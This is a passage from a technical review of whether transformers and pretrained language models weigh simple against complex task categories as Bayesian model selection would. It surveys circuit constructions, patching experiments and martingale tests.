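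The published experiments train a separate network on each of three problems: draws from urns, linear regression and order-1 Markov chains. Within each problem, they test whether the network's beliefs resemble a memorised list of training tasks or the full distribution from which those tasks were drawn. They reproduce the shift from memorising to generalising as the list grows, but they do not recover beliefs about task categories, and no network has to choose between a simple and a complex category.

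The method could be extended to that question. In the rotation problem, researchers could have a network complete the map many times after two consistent pairs, then compare how often it produces a rotation with a Bayesian predictor's rate of about 94%. For Markov chains, they could check whether long continuations had the repeated rows of an order-1 table. But sampling magnifies small inconsistencies in the network's predictions, and Aswadi and colleagues have no practical test of whether the method's assumptions hold for a trained transformer. On unfamiliar regression prompts, they recovered beliefs that matched neither the memorised list nor the full distribution, and could not tell whether the network really held those beliefs or the method had stopped working.

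## Evidence from inside the networks

To weight a simple and a complex category correctly, a network has to predict the next symbol from the context under each category, score how well each category accounts for the context, and use those scores to weight the predictions. For Markov chains, the predictions come from bigram and tetragram counts, and the ideal score is the log evidence. Researchers know much more about how transformers compute the predictions than about how they compute the scores.

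A network could compute the log evidence in at least two ways. It could collect the counts for every row of the transition table and apply the factorial formula. Or a later layer could take the probability each category assigned to each symbol that actually came next, and add up the logarithms. Both methods give the same number, by the chain rule of probability. With the second method, no part of the network would compute a complexity penalty, because the flexible category's poor early predictions already lower its total. Failing to find a penalty inside a network would therefore not be evidence against Bayesian selection.

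Correlational evidence consists of patterns that match a proposed computation, such as predicted attention patterns or internal vectors from which researchers can decode a quantity. Causal evidence comes from changing part of the network and observing the effect on its output. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with its average, while patching replaces it with the contribution from a different input.

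### Induction heads and single-category statistics

The two-layer circuit from the first section is called an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages the tokens that followed them. For order-3 chains, three first-layer heads can store the three preceding tokens, and the second layer can match on all three.

Gibson and colleagues provide causal evidence that trained networks use this circuit. For one connection at a time, they replaced the vector passing between two components with its average over a batch of inputs and measured how much the output changed. In networks that had learned bigram statistics, the connections that mattered formed an induction head. The signals also passed through the first layer's feedforward network, which processes each position separately and is not strictly necessary for an induction head. With minor alterations, networks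 restricted to the traced circuits kept much of their performance. All the chains had order 1, so this evidence covers predictions within one category, not the choice between nested categories.

Their experiments also suggest why a network might never develop the statistics for a second category. If two circuits contribute to the same output, the one that predicts better early in training gains influence, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. When Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the learning of the induction head, the network needed roughly twice as many training chains before it generalised instead of memorising. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. Similar competition could explain why networks kept using bigrams when order-3 sequences were rare in training, but these experiments did not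 include chains of different orders.

### What the constructions establish

A construction is a set of hand-chosen weights that makes a transformer carry out a given computation. It proves that the architecture can do the computation, but gradient descent may find a different solution.

Deora and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that outputs the whole table of observed transition frequencies. The first layer stores each token's predecessor, as in an induction head. The second layer has one head for each row of the table. The head for B, for example, attends equally to all positions that follow a B, so the average of the tokens there is the row for B.

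The construction does not compute the posterior over categories. Attention computes averages, so a head returns a frequency of one half whether there were two observations or two hundred, but model evidence depends on the counts. Another head that attended equally to every position could supply each symbol's share of the context, and the network could recover the counts from these shares and the context length. It would still have to turn the counts into evidence and compare the categories, and the lemma does not show how.

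Trained networks also need far fewer heads than this construction does. Even two-layer networks with a single second-layer head inferred whether the context had order 1 or 3.

In earlier theoretical work, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), Bai and colleagues showed that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms according to its prompt, and even between regression and classification. Deora and colleagues point out that the categories in that work did not form a hierarchy in which the complex one could fully explain data from the simple one. Telling regression from classification requires no complexity penalty, since the two kinds of labels already look different.

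### Selective induction heads

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a circuit with all three ingredients, in a problem where the categories are not nested. In each sequence, the next symbol depends on the symbol k steps back. The lag k changes between sequences, but the transition table P is always the same, so the network can store P in its weights. To predict well, it only has to work out the lag.

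For equal priors, the Bayesian weight of lag k is proportional to the probability of the whole context under that lag. The constructed circuit uses a different score. For each symbol x at position i, it computes the share

$$s_{i,k} = \frac{P(x_i \mid x_{i-k})}{\sum_l P(x_i \mid x_{i-l})},$$

where the sum runs over all the possible lags. It then averages the shares over the n scored positions and gives lag k a weight proportional to

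$$\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{n} \sum_i s_{i,k}\right),$$

where β controls how strongly the circuit favours the lag with the highest average.

The computation takes three attention layers:

1. At every position, the first layer attends to the symbols at the possible lags. Its attention scores are log transition probabilities, so the usual normalisation of attention weights turns them into the shares.
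2. The second layer averages the shares over the context. Neighbouring positions store shares for different lags in overlapping places, so with three lags each head reads only every third position. Three heads, each starting one position later, cover the whole context without mixing the lags.
3. The third layer uses the averages as attention scores. It attends to the symbols on which the next one could depend and mostly copies the one at the best-scoring lag. The output layer then looks up that symbol's row in the transition table.

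A small example with lags 1 and 2 shows how this can differ from the Bayesian answer. Suppose that each letter repeats with probability 0.66, moves to the next letter in the cycle A, B, C, A with probability 0.33, and moves to the previous one with probability 0.01. The context is

A A B B C C A A B B C B

The first two letters have the same probability under both lags, which leaves ten to score. Five of these follow two identical letters, so they also have the same probability under both lags. Another four repeat the letter just before them, so their probability is 0.66 under lag 1 and 0.33 under lag 2. The final B has probability 0.01 under lag 1, because it follows a C, and 0.66 under lag 2.

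The four repeats favour lag 1 by 16 to 1 and the final letter favours lag 2 by 66 to 1, so the Bayesian odds are 4.1 to 1 for lag 2. But the average share is 0.518 for lag 1 and 0.482 for lag 2, so the circuit gives lag 1 more weight. The table shows the resulting predictions.

| Weighting | Weight on lag 1 | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
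| Averaged shares, β = 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The results differ because a share always lies between 0 and 1. One nearly impossible transition can cancel only about three of the mildly favourable ones here, whereas in the Bayesian calculation it outweighs six. The averaged score also does not depend on the amount of evidence. Doubling the context length while keeping the same average shares would square the Bayesian odds but leave the circuit's weights unchanged.

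In long contexts this usually matters little, because the correct lag should have the highest average share, and a large β then selects it. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the correct lag has the highest expected share when there are two lags and in some other special cases, but they rely on simulations for the general case.

They then trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 128 symbols. The networks predicted about as well as the construction, which matched a predictor that always picks the most probable lag. The networks' first and third layers had nearly the same attention maps as the construction, and the first layer's scores were proportional to the log transition probabilities. They also tried two-layer networks with different arrangements of heads on lags 1, 2 and 3, and all of them failed.

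This evidence is correlational, and some of the results do not fit the construction. Networks limited to one head in the second layer did better than the one-head version of the circuit, and D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret how. With only two possible lags, the trained networks performed on short contexts more like full Bayesian averaging than like picking the most probable lag. A trained network may therefore weight the lags better than the circuit that its attention maps resemble.

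The problem also leaves out the Occam factor. Every sequence uses the same known table, so each lag is a single hypothesis with no free parameters, and its evidence equals its likelihood. Averaged shares would be a poor score for some nested categories. In the experiments by Dalal and colleagues, one contradictory pair rules out all rotations, and their network's uncertainty jumped as soon as such a pair appeared. After several consistent pairs, a bounded share for the contradiction would not lower the rotations' average enough to produce that jump.

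### Mirror descent and mixtures of lags

The same shares are better suited to a related problem, studied in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), where the lag can change from symbol to symbol. Each sequence has its own lag probabilities, drawn uniformly, and the network has to infer them. A symbol that is improbable under lag 1 is weak evidence here about the lags of the other symbols, because it may have used lag 2.

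The Bayesian predictor uses the posterior average of the lag probabilities, which has no simple formula. Mirror descent approximates this average. It starts with equal weights, multiplies each by an exponential factor that depends on how much increasing that weight would improve the fit, and rescales the weights to sum to one. After one step, each weight is proportional to the exponential of a constant times the lag's total share. D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that performs this step exactly. They also prove that, with the right step size, the result matches the Bayesian average to first order when the evidence is weak.

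For the twelve-letter context above, the exact posterior average for lag 1 is 0.51 and the one-step estimate is 0.56. Both are far from the Bayesian weight of 0.20 in the earlier problem, which used the same context and transition table, because the correct weighting depends on whether one lag generated the whole sequence.

Trained three-layer networks matched the one-step estimate, coming close to the Bayesian predictor on short sequences and falling behind it on longer ones. Their attention maps resembled those of the construction, and their first layer had learned a close approximation of the true transition table. Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that the networks carry out those steps.

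This evidence is also correlational. It suggests that a transformer might match Bayesian predictions only approximately because its fixed number of layers may allow only a few steps of an iterative method. It does not test selection between nested categories. A sequence that uses lag 1 throughout is a special case of the mixture, but the training distribution assigns such sequences no separate probability, so the Bayesian predictor has no distinct simple category to favor.

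### Blending n-grams of different orders

The blending of partial matches described earlier combines statistics of several orders without comparing categories. The circuit in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives every earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching symbols. Suppose that each matching letter multiplies a position's weight by 3. In the sixteen-letter string from the first section, which ends in C A B, a full match then has weight 27, a two-letter match 9, a one-letter match 3, and no match 1. Since even positions with no match have some weight, the circuit predicts A, B and C with probabilities 0.44, 0.09 and 0.47. Full matches alone would give 0.50, 0 and 0.50.

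Whether this blending helps depends on the prior. If the rows are drawn independently, blending can only compensate for the lack of smoothing. Under the hierarchical prior, which makes related rows alike, the Bayesian predictor also uses evidence from shorter matches. On order-2 chains drawn from such a prior, a version of the circuit with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as fully trained transformers, and all of them beat rules that add a fixed constant to each count. The trained networks gave more weight to a match on the latest symbol than to one on the symbol before it, as the structure of the prior would suggest. The paper does not determine which weights would be optimal for this circuit.

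The evidence is correlational because it consists of a construction and of attention patterns and weights that match it. The order of the chains was fixed, so no network had to choose between nested orders.

The formula shows that this circuit could not make that choice by itself. Its weights depend on how often each kind of match occurs, but not on which symbols followed the matches. Those symbols are the evidence for or against order 3, because they show whether rows with the same last letter differ. A head with fixed match weights would blend the orders in much the same way for order-1 and order-3 sequences. Deora and colleagues trained networks that moved from bigram to tetragram statistics depending on the source, so those networks must have had an additional mechanism.

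### Approximating likelihood ratios

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, looked for a direct comparison of two hypotheses. Each prompt contains labelled points from two normal distributions, and a two-layer transformer must classify a new point by which distribution produced it. If the distributions are known, the best decision depends only on the log-likelihood ratio, which is the difference between the log probabilities that the two distributions assign to the new point.

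In one task, the distributions had different variances. The network was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a calculation that used the true variances. Its outputs ranked the points in almost the same order as the correct ratios (rank correlation 0.98). In the other task, the distributions had different means, and both were shifted by a random amount. The network was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a calculation that used the true values. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because any predictor that must estimate the means from a finite prompt will do worse than one that knows them.

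Chaudhry and Gadkari studied the computation by applying the output layer to intermediate vectors, a technique known as the logit lens. In the task with different means, the correct ratio was partly visible at an intermediate stage, and some first-layer heads pushed directly towards the final decision. In the variance task, the intermediate vectors were almost uncorrelated with the ratio until the final layer. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the network uses a quick vote among heads for the means task and a longer calculation for the variance task.

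They describe these internal findings as correlational. They did remove some components before training and found that accuracy fell to chance if the attention scores could not be learned. These experiments show what the network needs in order to learn the task, but not how the trained network compares hypotheses.

Neither task has nested categories, and the ratio concerns one new point rather than the evidence in the whole prompt. Chaudhry and Gadkari propose extending the work to hypotheses with unknown parameters, where a network could average over the parameters or use only their best-fitting values. That would be a more relevant test, because the Occam factor comes from averaging over parameters.

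### Task vectors and a posterior over memorised chains

The closest causal evidence for an internal posterior comes from networks that memorise their training sources. When Gibson and colleagues trained networks on a small list of order-1 chains, the first attention layer turned each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, and the second averaged these vectors over the context rather than forming an induction head. The final feedforward network combined this average, which they call a task vector, with the current symbol to make the prediction.

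They then patched the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into the network while it processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions switched to the first chain's transition table, which shows that the network uses the task vector to select which stored table to apply.

The evidence that the vector represents a posterior is correlational. During training, the vector's information about the chain's identity grew towards the maximum possible, and a linear decoding analysis indicated that the vector represented the posterior over chains rather than the pair frequencies. The patching experiment alone does not establish this, because a vector that encoded only the most likely chain could also switch the prediction. Patching in vectors from short, ambiguous contexts would be more informative, because a network that uses a posterior should then mix the stored tables in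 proportion to the chains' posterior probabilities.

Averaging over pairs suits this problem because the log likelihood of a known chain is a sum with one term for each pair of neighbouring symbols. If each pair's vector lists its log probability under every stored chain, multiplying the average of these vectors by the number of pairs gives all the log likelihoods. Adding any log priors and normalising then gives the posterior.

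The evidence for a category of unknown chains is not a sum of this kind, because the probability of each new transition depends on the earlier counts. The network would have to collect the counts first and then apply a nonlinear calculation, but it could still use a similar circuit. With three symbols, the frequencies of the 81 possible four-symbol strings contain nearly all the information needed to compare orders 1 and 3. The main network trained by Deora and colleagues had vectors with 192 entries, which is enough to hold these frequencies. Gibson and colleagues also found that, with a suitable architecture, a minimal model of the averaging circuit could predict chains outside its training list as well as memorised ones. Two networks that make the same bigram predictions may therefore compute them differently.

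Patching could also test whether a network represents the choice between nested categories separately from the transition probabilities. Researchers would first need to find activity that carries the inferred order, then transfer it from an order-3 sequence to an order-1 sequence. If that activity sets the category weights, the output should move from the order-1 sequence's bigram frequencies to the same sequence's tetragram frequencies. If the output moved towards the order-3 sequence's transition probabilities instead, the transferred activity would have carried those probabilities as well as the order.

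## Tests on pretrained models

Nobody knows what prior over task categories a language model learns from natural text, so researchers cannot calculate the right answer as they can in controlled experiments. When such a model gives a simple answer, the reason may be model evidence, but it may also be the simple rule's familiarity, its position in the prompt or the wording.

The prior matters even when there is only one category. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gave language models sequences of biased coin flips and concluded that they update roughly as Bayes' rule requires in simple cases, and that poor priors may explain weaker performance in more complex ones. *BayesBench* (2026) reported less favourable results from a test in which models saw 100 flips, one per turn, and predicted the next flip after each. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but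 smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. After many flips, any smooth prior gives a prediction near the observed frequency, so an odd prior probably doesn't explain overconfidence that persists.

### Copying one bit or taking a majority

Deora and colleagues tested GPT-4 on strings of five, six or seven binary digits, using two labelling rules. The simple rule outputs the first bit. The complex rule outputs the more common value among three positions, which stay the same within a prompt. In the ambiguous prompts, every example fit both rules, but the rules disagreed on the final query. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's most probable answer tended to match the first bit.

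The effect of category size is easy to calculate here. With d bits there are d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 possible triples of positions, which makes 10 for five bits. If the complex category gives all triples equal probability and m of them fit every example, the Bayes factor for copying the first bit is

$$B = \frac{d(d-1)(d-2)}{6m}.$$

For the input 10101 with label 1, seven of the ten triples contain a majority of ones, so the Bayes factor B is only 1.4. Further examples rule out more triples, but at least one always remains because Deora and colleagues built each prompt around it. B therefore cannot exceed 10 with five bits, 20 with six or 35 with seven. These limits assume that the simple category contains only "copy the first bit". If it instead contains all five rules that copy a single bit, B is only 2 when one rule of each kind remains.

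GPT-4's prior could easily outweigh factors of this size. Labels that repeat part of the input are probably far more common in its training text than majority votes over three unmarked positions. Position is another possible explanation, since the copied bit always came first, so it was easy to find. Moving it to a different place in each prompt would show whether the preference depends on position.

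Deora and colleagues also counted only the most probable answer, which doesn't show how strong the preference was. A weight of 0.55 on the simple rule would look the same as 0.99. Measuring the answer's probability would have allowed a better test. Going from five bits to seven raises the limit on the Bayes factor from 10 to 35, which adds at most 1.25 nats to the log odds, but it should hardly change how familiar copying the first bit is.

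Deora and colleagues also used prompts that only the complex rule could explain, and GPT-4's answers then agreed more often with that rule. But they chose examples on which the two rules disagreed, so every label was the opposite of the first bit. The rule "reverse the first bit" fits all the examples and gives the expected answer to the query, so GPT-4 could have answered correctly without considering a majority.

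The two categories are not nested either, because no majority of three different bits always equals the first bit. The experiment shows that GPT-4 favoured a simple, familiar rule when two rules fitted, but gives little reason to attribute this preference to model evidence.

### Involutions in a text prompt

Dalal and colleagues also tested how language models choose between involutions, which send b to a whenever they send a to b, and all one-to-one maps on 16 numbers. The prompt called f a "bijection" (a one-to-one map), listed up to seven pairs such as f(3) = 9, and ended with a query such as f(9) =. The table gives the average errors in entropy and in the implied posterior probability of involutions.

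| Model | Source of the probabilities | Entropy error (bits) | Posterior error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five most probable tokens | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Five most probable tokens | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five most probable tokens | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 sampled answers | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All five pretrained models became more certain as the number of pairs increased, and their implied posteriors moved in the right direction. But the models were much less accurate than the small transformers trained on this problem, whose posterior errors were 0.003 and 0.004.

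Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error and the largest posterior error. Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread, not which output it favours, so a model can be about as certain as it should be while favouring the wrong output. If half of the test sequences come from involutions, a posterior error of 0.50 is no better than always giving involutions zero probability, because the correct posterior averages 0.50 over all sequences.

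Some of the entropy error comes from the measurements. Estimating a prediction from 20 samples makes it look more concentrated than it is. After two pairs of new symbols, the exact prediction for a returning output has an entropy of 2.52 bits, but an estimate from 20 samples would average only about 2.01, so even a perfect predictor would appear to be off by about half a bit. For OpenAI's models, Dalal and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other tokens, which tends to make predictions look too uncertain. But sampling cannot explain a posterior error of 0.50, because a perfect predictor sampled 20 times would be off by only about 0.09 in the same position.

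A more serious problem is the prior. Dalal and colleagues calculated the correct posteriors with a prior probability of one half for involutions, but they never told the language models to expect this. A perfect Bayesian with a prior of 1% would do badly on their measure:

| Pairs seen | Bayes factor for involutions | Posterior with a 50% prior | Posterior with a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
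| 4 | 20.3 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 244 | 0.996 | 0.71 |

Even 1% is high if one takes the prompt literally, because only about one in ten million one-to-one maps on 16 numbers is an involution without fixed points. Someone who considered all one-to-one maps equally likely would be right to spread the prediction over the unused outputs, even after seeing several reciprocal pairs.

Dalal and colleagues also asked three of the models to think step by step before answering. GPT-4o was then right 9.0% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.0%. Guessing among the outputs not yet used would succeed about 8% of the time if the queries came equally often after each number of pairs from zero to seven. GPT-4o's written reasoning correctly limited the output to the remaining numbers, but it did not identify the reciprocal pattern and ended in a guess among them.

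GPT-4o's next-token probabilities did better. Its most probable token was right 21.4% of the time, and it gave the correct answer a probability of 98.7% where the reciprocal evidence was strong. Overall accuracy would have been higher if such positions had made up more than about a fifth of the queries. The model's immediate predictions therefore reflected a pattern that its explanations missed. Dalal and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they used a single prompt template and small samples.

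All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do now, but the unknown prior would still be a problem if the test were run on a newer model.

### Simplicity in written explanations

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether more recent models write simple explanations. A later revision extended the tests to GPT-5.4. Each question describes an invented world of categories arranged in a tree, leaves out some facts, and lists observations that depend on them. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain all the observations.

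Sun and Saparov illustrate their measure of parsimony with a familiar version. The missing facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Suppose a model gives the first two correctly but replaces the third with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses still explain every observation. The quality score is

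$$q = \frac{\text{average number of uses of each proposed hypothesis}}{\text{average number of uses of each true hypothesis}},$$

where a use is one appearance in the proofs of the observations. The proposed hypotheses appear 10 times in total, or twice each, while the true ones appear three times each, so the score is 0.67. Simply restating the observations would give a score of one third, since each statement would explain only itself. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

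With one missing fact and a one-level tree, the models generally explained the observations and found the intended hypothesis more than 80% of the time. Questions with several missing facts were much harder. When the tree grew from one level to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all the models gave a valid explanation at least 20% of the time, but they rarely gave the simplest one.

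The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B. On shallow trees they often explained the observations almost perfectly, but they found the simplest explanation less often, and their success at this fell faster as the trees got taller. Eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved the results on tall trees, while examples with simpler trees gave no significant improvement.

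Common mistakes included restating observations and proposing separate facts where the tree allowed a general one. Other mistakes, such as reversing "all cats are mammals" or inventing an entity, had little to do with simplicity. A low score can therefore result from faulty logic or search as well as from a weak preference for simple explanations.

The simplicity in this test also differs from the kind that affects model evidence. Neither "All rodents are mammals" nor the separate statements about rats and squirrels have free parameters, and both explanations fully account for the observations. Any preference between them therefore has to come from their prior probabilities, not from averaging over parameters.

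Writing down one explanation is also a different task from predicting. A Bayesian predictor averages over explanations, so it never has to find or name the simplest one. A model might write two narrow rules and still give a high probability to the next unfamiliar rodent being a mammal. GPT-4o's results on involutions show such a mismatch. Researchers could study how the two abilities relate by asking each model for predictions about new cases as well as its hypotheses.

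### Simple and complex continuations of a time series

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested predictions directly in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, using Chronos forecasting models. These models turn each measurement into a token and are trained with the same kind of loss as language models. The context followed a straight line or a single sine wave. One possible continuation kept to that pattern, and the other added more sine waves.

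Yu and colleagues measured the difference in complexity as the number of bits needed to specify the added waves' frequencies, heights and starting points. They then checked how often the model assigned a higher probability to the simple continuation than to the complex one. This rate was 50% by design when the two were equally complex, and it approached 100% as the difference grew. The largest Chronos model favored the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones did.

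Part of the rising curve comes from the design. As the complexity difference grew, Yu and colleagues removed hints of the extra waves from the context, reduced the noise and made the waves stronger, so the complex continuation became a worse match for the context as well as longer to describe. The comparison between model sizes is more informative because all the models were tested on the same kinds of pairs. Still, a larger model might continue the visible pattern more accurately and with less uncertainty, which would raise its win rate without it comparing categories.

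A model can also prefer one simple continuation while assigning more probability to the complex category as a whole. Suppose it assigns extra waves 100 times the probability of no extra waves, and divides that probability equally among 1,024 versions. The simple continuation is then about ten times as probable as any particular complex one. To recover the category probabilities, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the complex continuations or sample many forecasts and count how often extra waves appear.

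### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tried to avoid the problem of the unknown prior. They tested a condition that a Bayesian predictor must meet, whatever its prior, if it treats the data as exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when their order is irrelevant, as with repeated flips of one coin.

The condition is that, given the data so far, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

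$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n).$$

To check this, one lets the model generate the observations in between and averages its later predictions over many continuations. The average should not drift, because flips the model generated itself add no information about the coin. A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale.

After a coin gives three heads and one tail, the add-one rule predicts heads with probability 4/6, or 2/3. An imagined head raises the prediction to 5/7, and an imagined tail lowers it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 gives 2/3 again. An overconfident predictor that squares the odds gives heads a probability of 0.800. Its next prediction is 0.862 after a head and 0.640 after a tail, which average 0.818 when weighted by its own probabilities of 0.800 and 0.200. This predictor fails the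 test because its average prediction rises without any new data.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, models fell outside the range more often. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

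Falck and colleagues recognise that long continuations are a severe test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and large violations. They also measured how quickly the uncertainty implied by the continuations shrank with more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian uncertainty would.

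They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The result is evidence against a Bayesian predictor that treats the data as exchangeable, but some Bayesian predictors should fail the test, including the earlier mixture of coins and order-1 chains. After 0 1 0 1 0, that mixture gives a probability of 0.692 that the next symbol is a 1, but only 0.375 that the one after that is a 1, because it predicts that the alternation will probably continue. A language model is trained on many ordered patterns and may reasonably allow for them in a list of flips. This explanation is weaker after many random flips, when the coin and chain categories make nearly the same predictions.

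A related condition, which bears directly on Occam's razor, is that a Bayesian predictor's category posterior after the next symbol, averaged over its own forecasts, must equal its current posterior. In the same example, the chain's posterior is 0.769, and a 1 would raise it to 0.833 while a 0 would lower it to 0.625. Weighting these two values by their probabilities gives 0.769 again. Researchers could apply this check without knowing the prior, wherever they can recover a model's category weights. The experiments by Falck and colleagues did not include a choice between categories.

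### Replies to the martingale result

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) accepts the negative conclusion and finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent Bayesian predictions in practice. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) agree that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but argue that the important question is how much this sensitivity adds to the log loss.

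The extra loss from using one arbitrary order is the loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all permissible orders, plus the loss that this averaging would remove. After 256 random binary symbols, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits, and those of the 14B model by 0.011 bits. Averaging the 7B model's predictions over different orders reduced its difference to about 0.002 bits, so most of the original difference came from the order used.

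These errors are small compared with one bit, the uncertainty of a fair flip, but less impressive compared with the ideal predictor's loss from not knowing the coin's bias, which is only about 0.003 bits after 256 flips. Agreement at this length is also weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because the observed frequencies of heads and tails give almost the same predictions.

Short contexts are more informative. With four examples and four possible symbols, the order-averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.12 bits from the Bayesian reference but much further from raw frequencies, which assign unseen symbols zero probability. The model was about as close to add-one smoothing as to the reference, which uses a slightly different prior. Chlon and colleagues point out that add-one smoothing is itself Bayesian, so this result is consistent with their interpretation. However, the result does not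 show whether the model averages over possible biases or has learned a smoothing rule.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order sensitivity to the signals that mark each token's position. Restarting these signals within each example made Qwen2.5-7B's predictions vary about 21 times less between orders but slightly increased its loss. Order had no effect on the predictions of small transformers they trained without position signals and with an output that pooled all positions equally.

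Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers generated independently by the model removed most of the drift.

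Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. Even the full property would not establish Bayesian inference over exchangeable data. For example, a predictor could move its probability of heads one tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. From 0.60, it would go to 0.64 after a head and 0.54 after a tail. Weighted by the predicted probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, these values average 0.60, so the predictor passes the test. Yet it gives recent flips more weight than old ones, so its prediction depends on their order.
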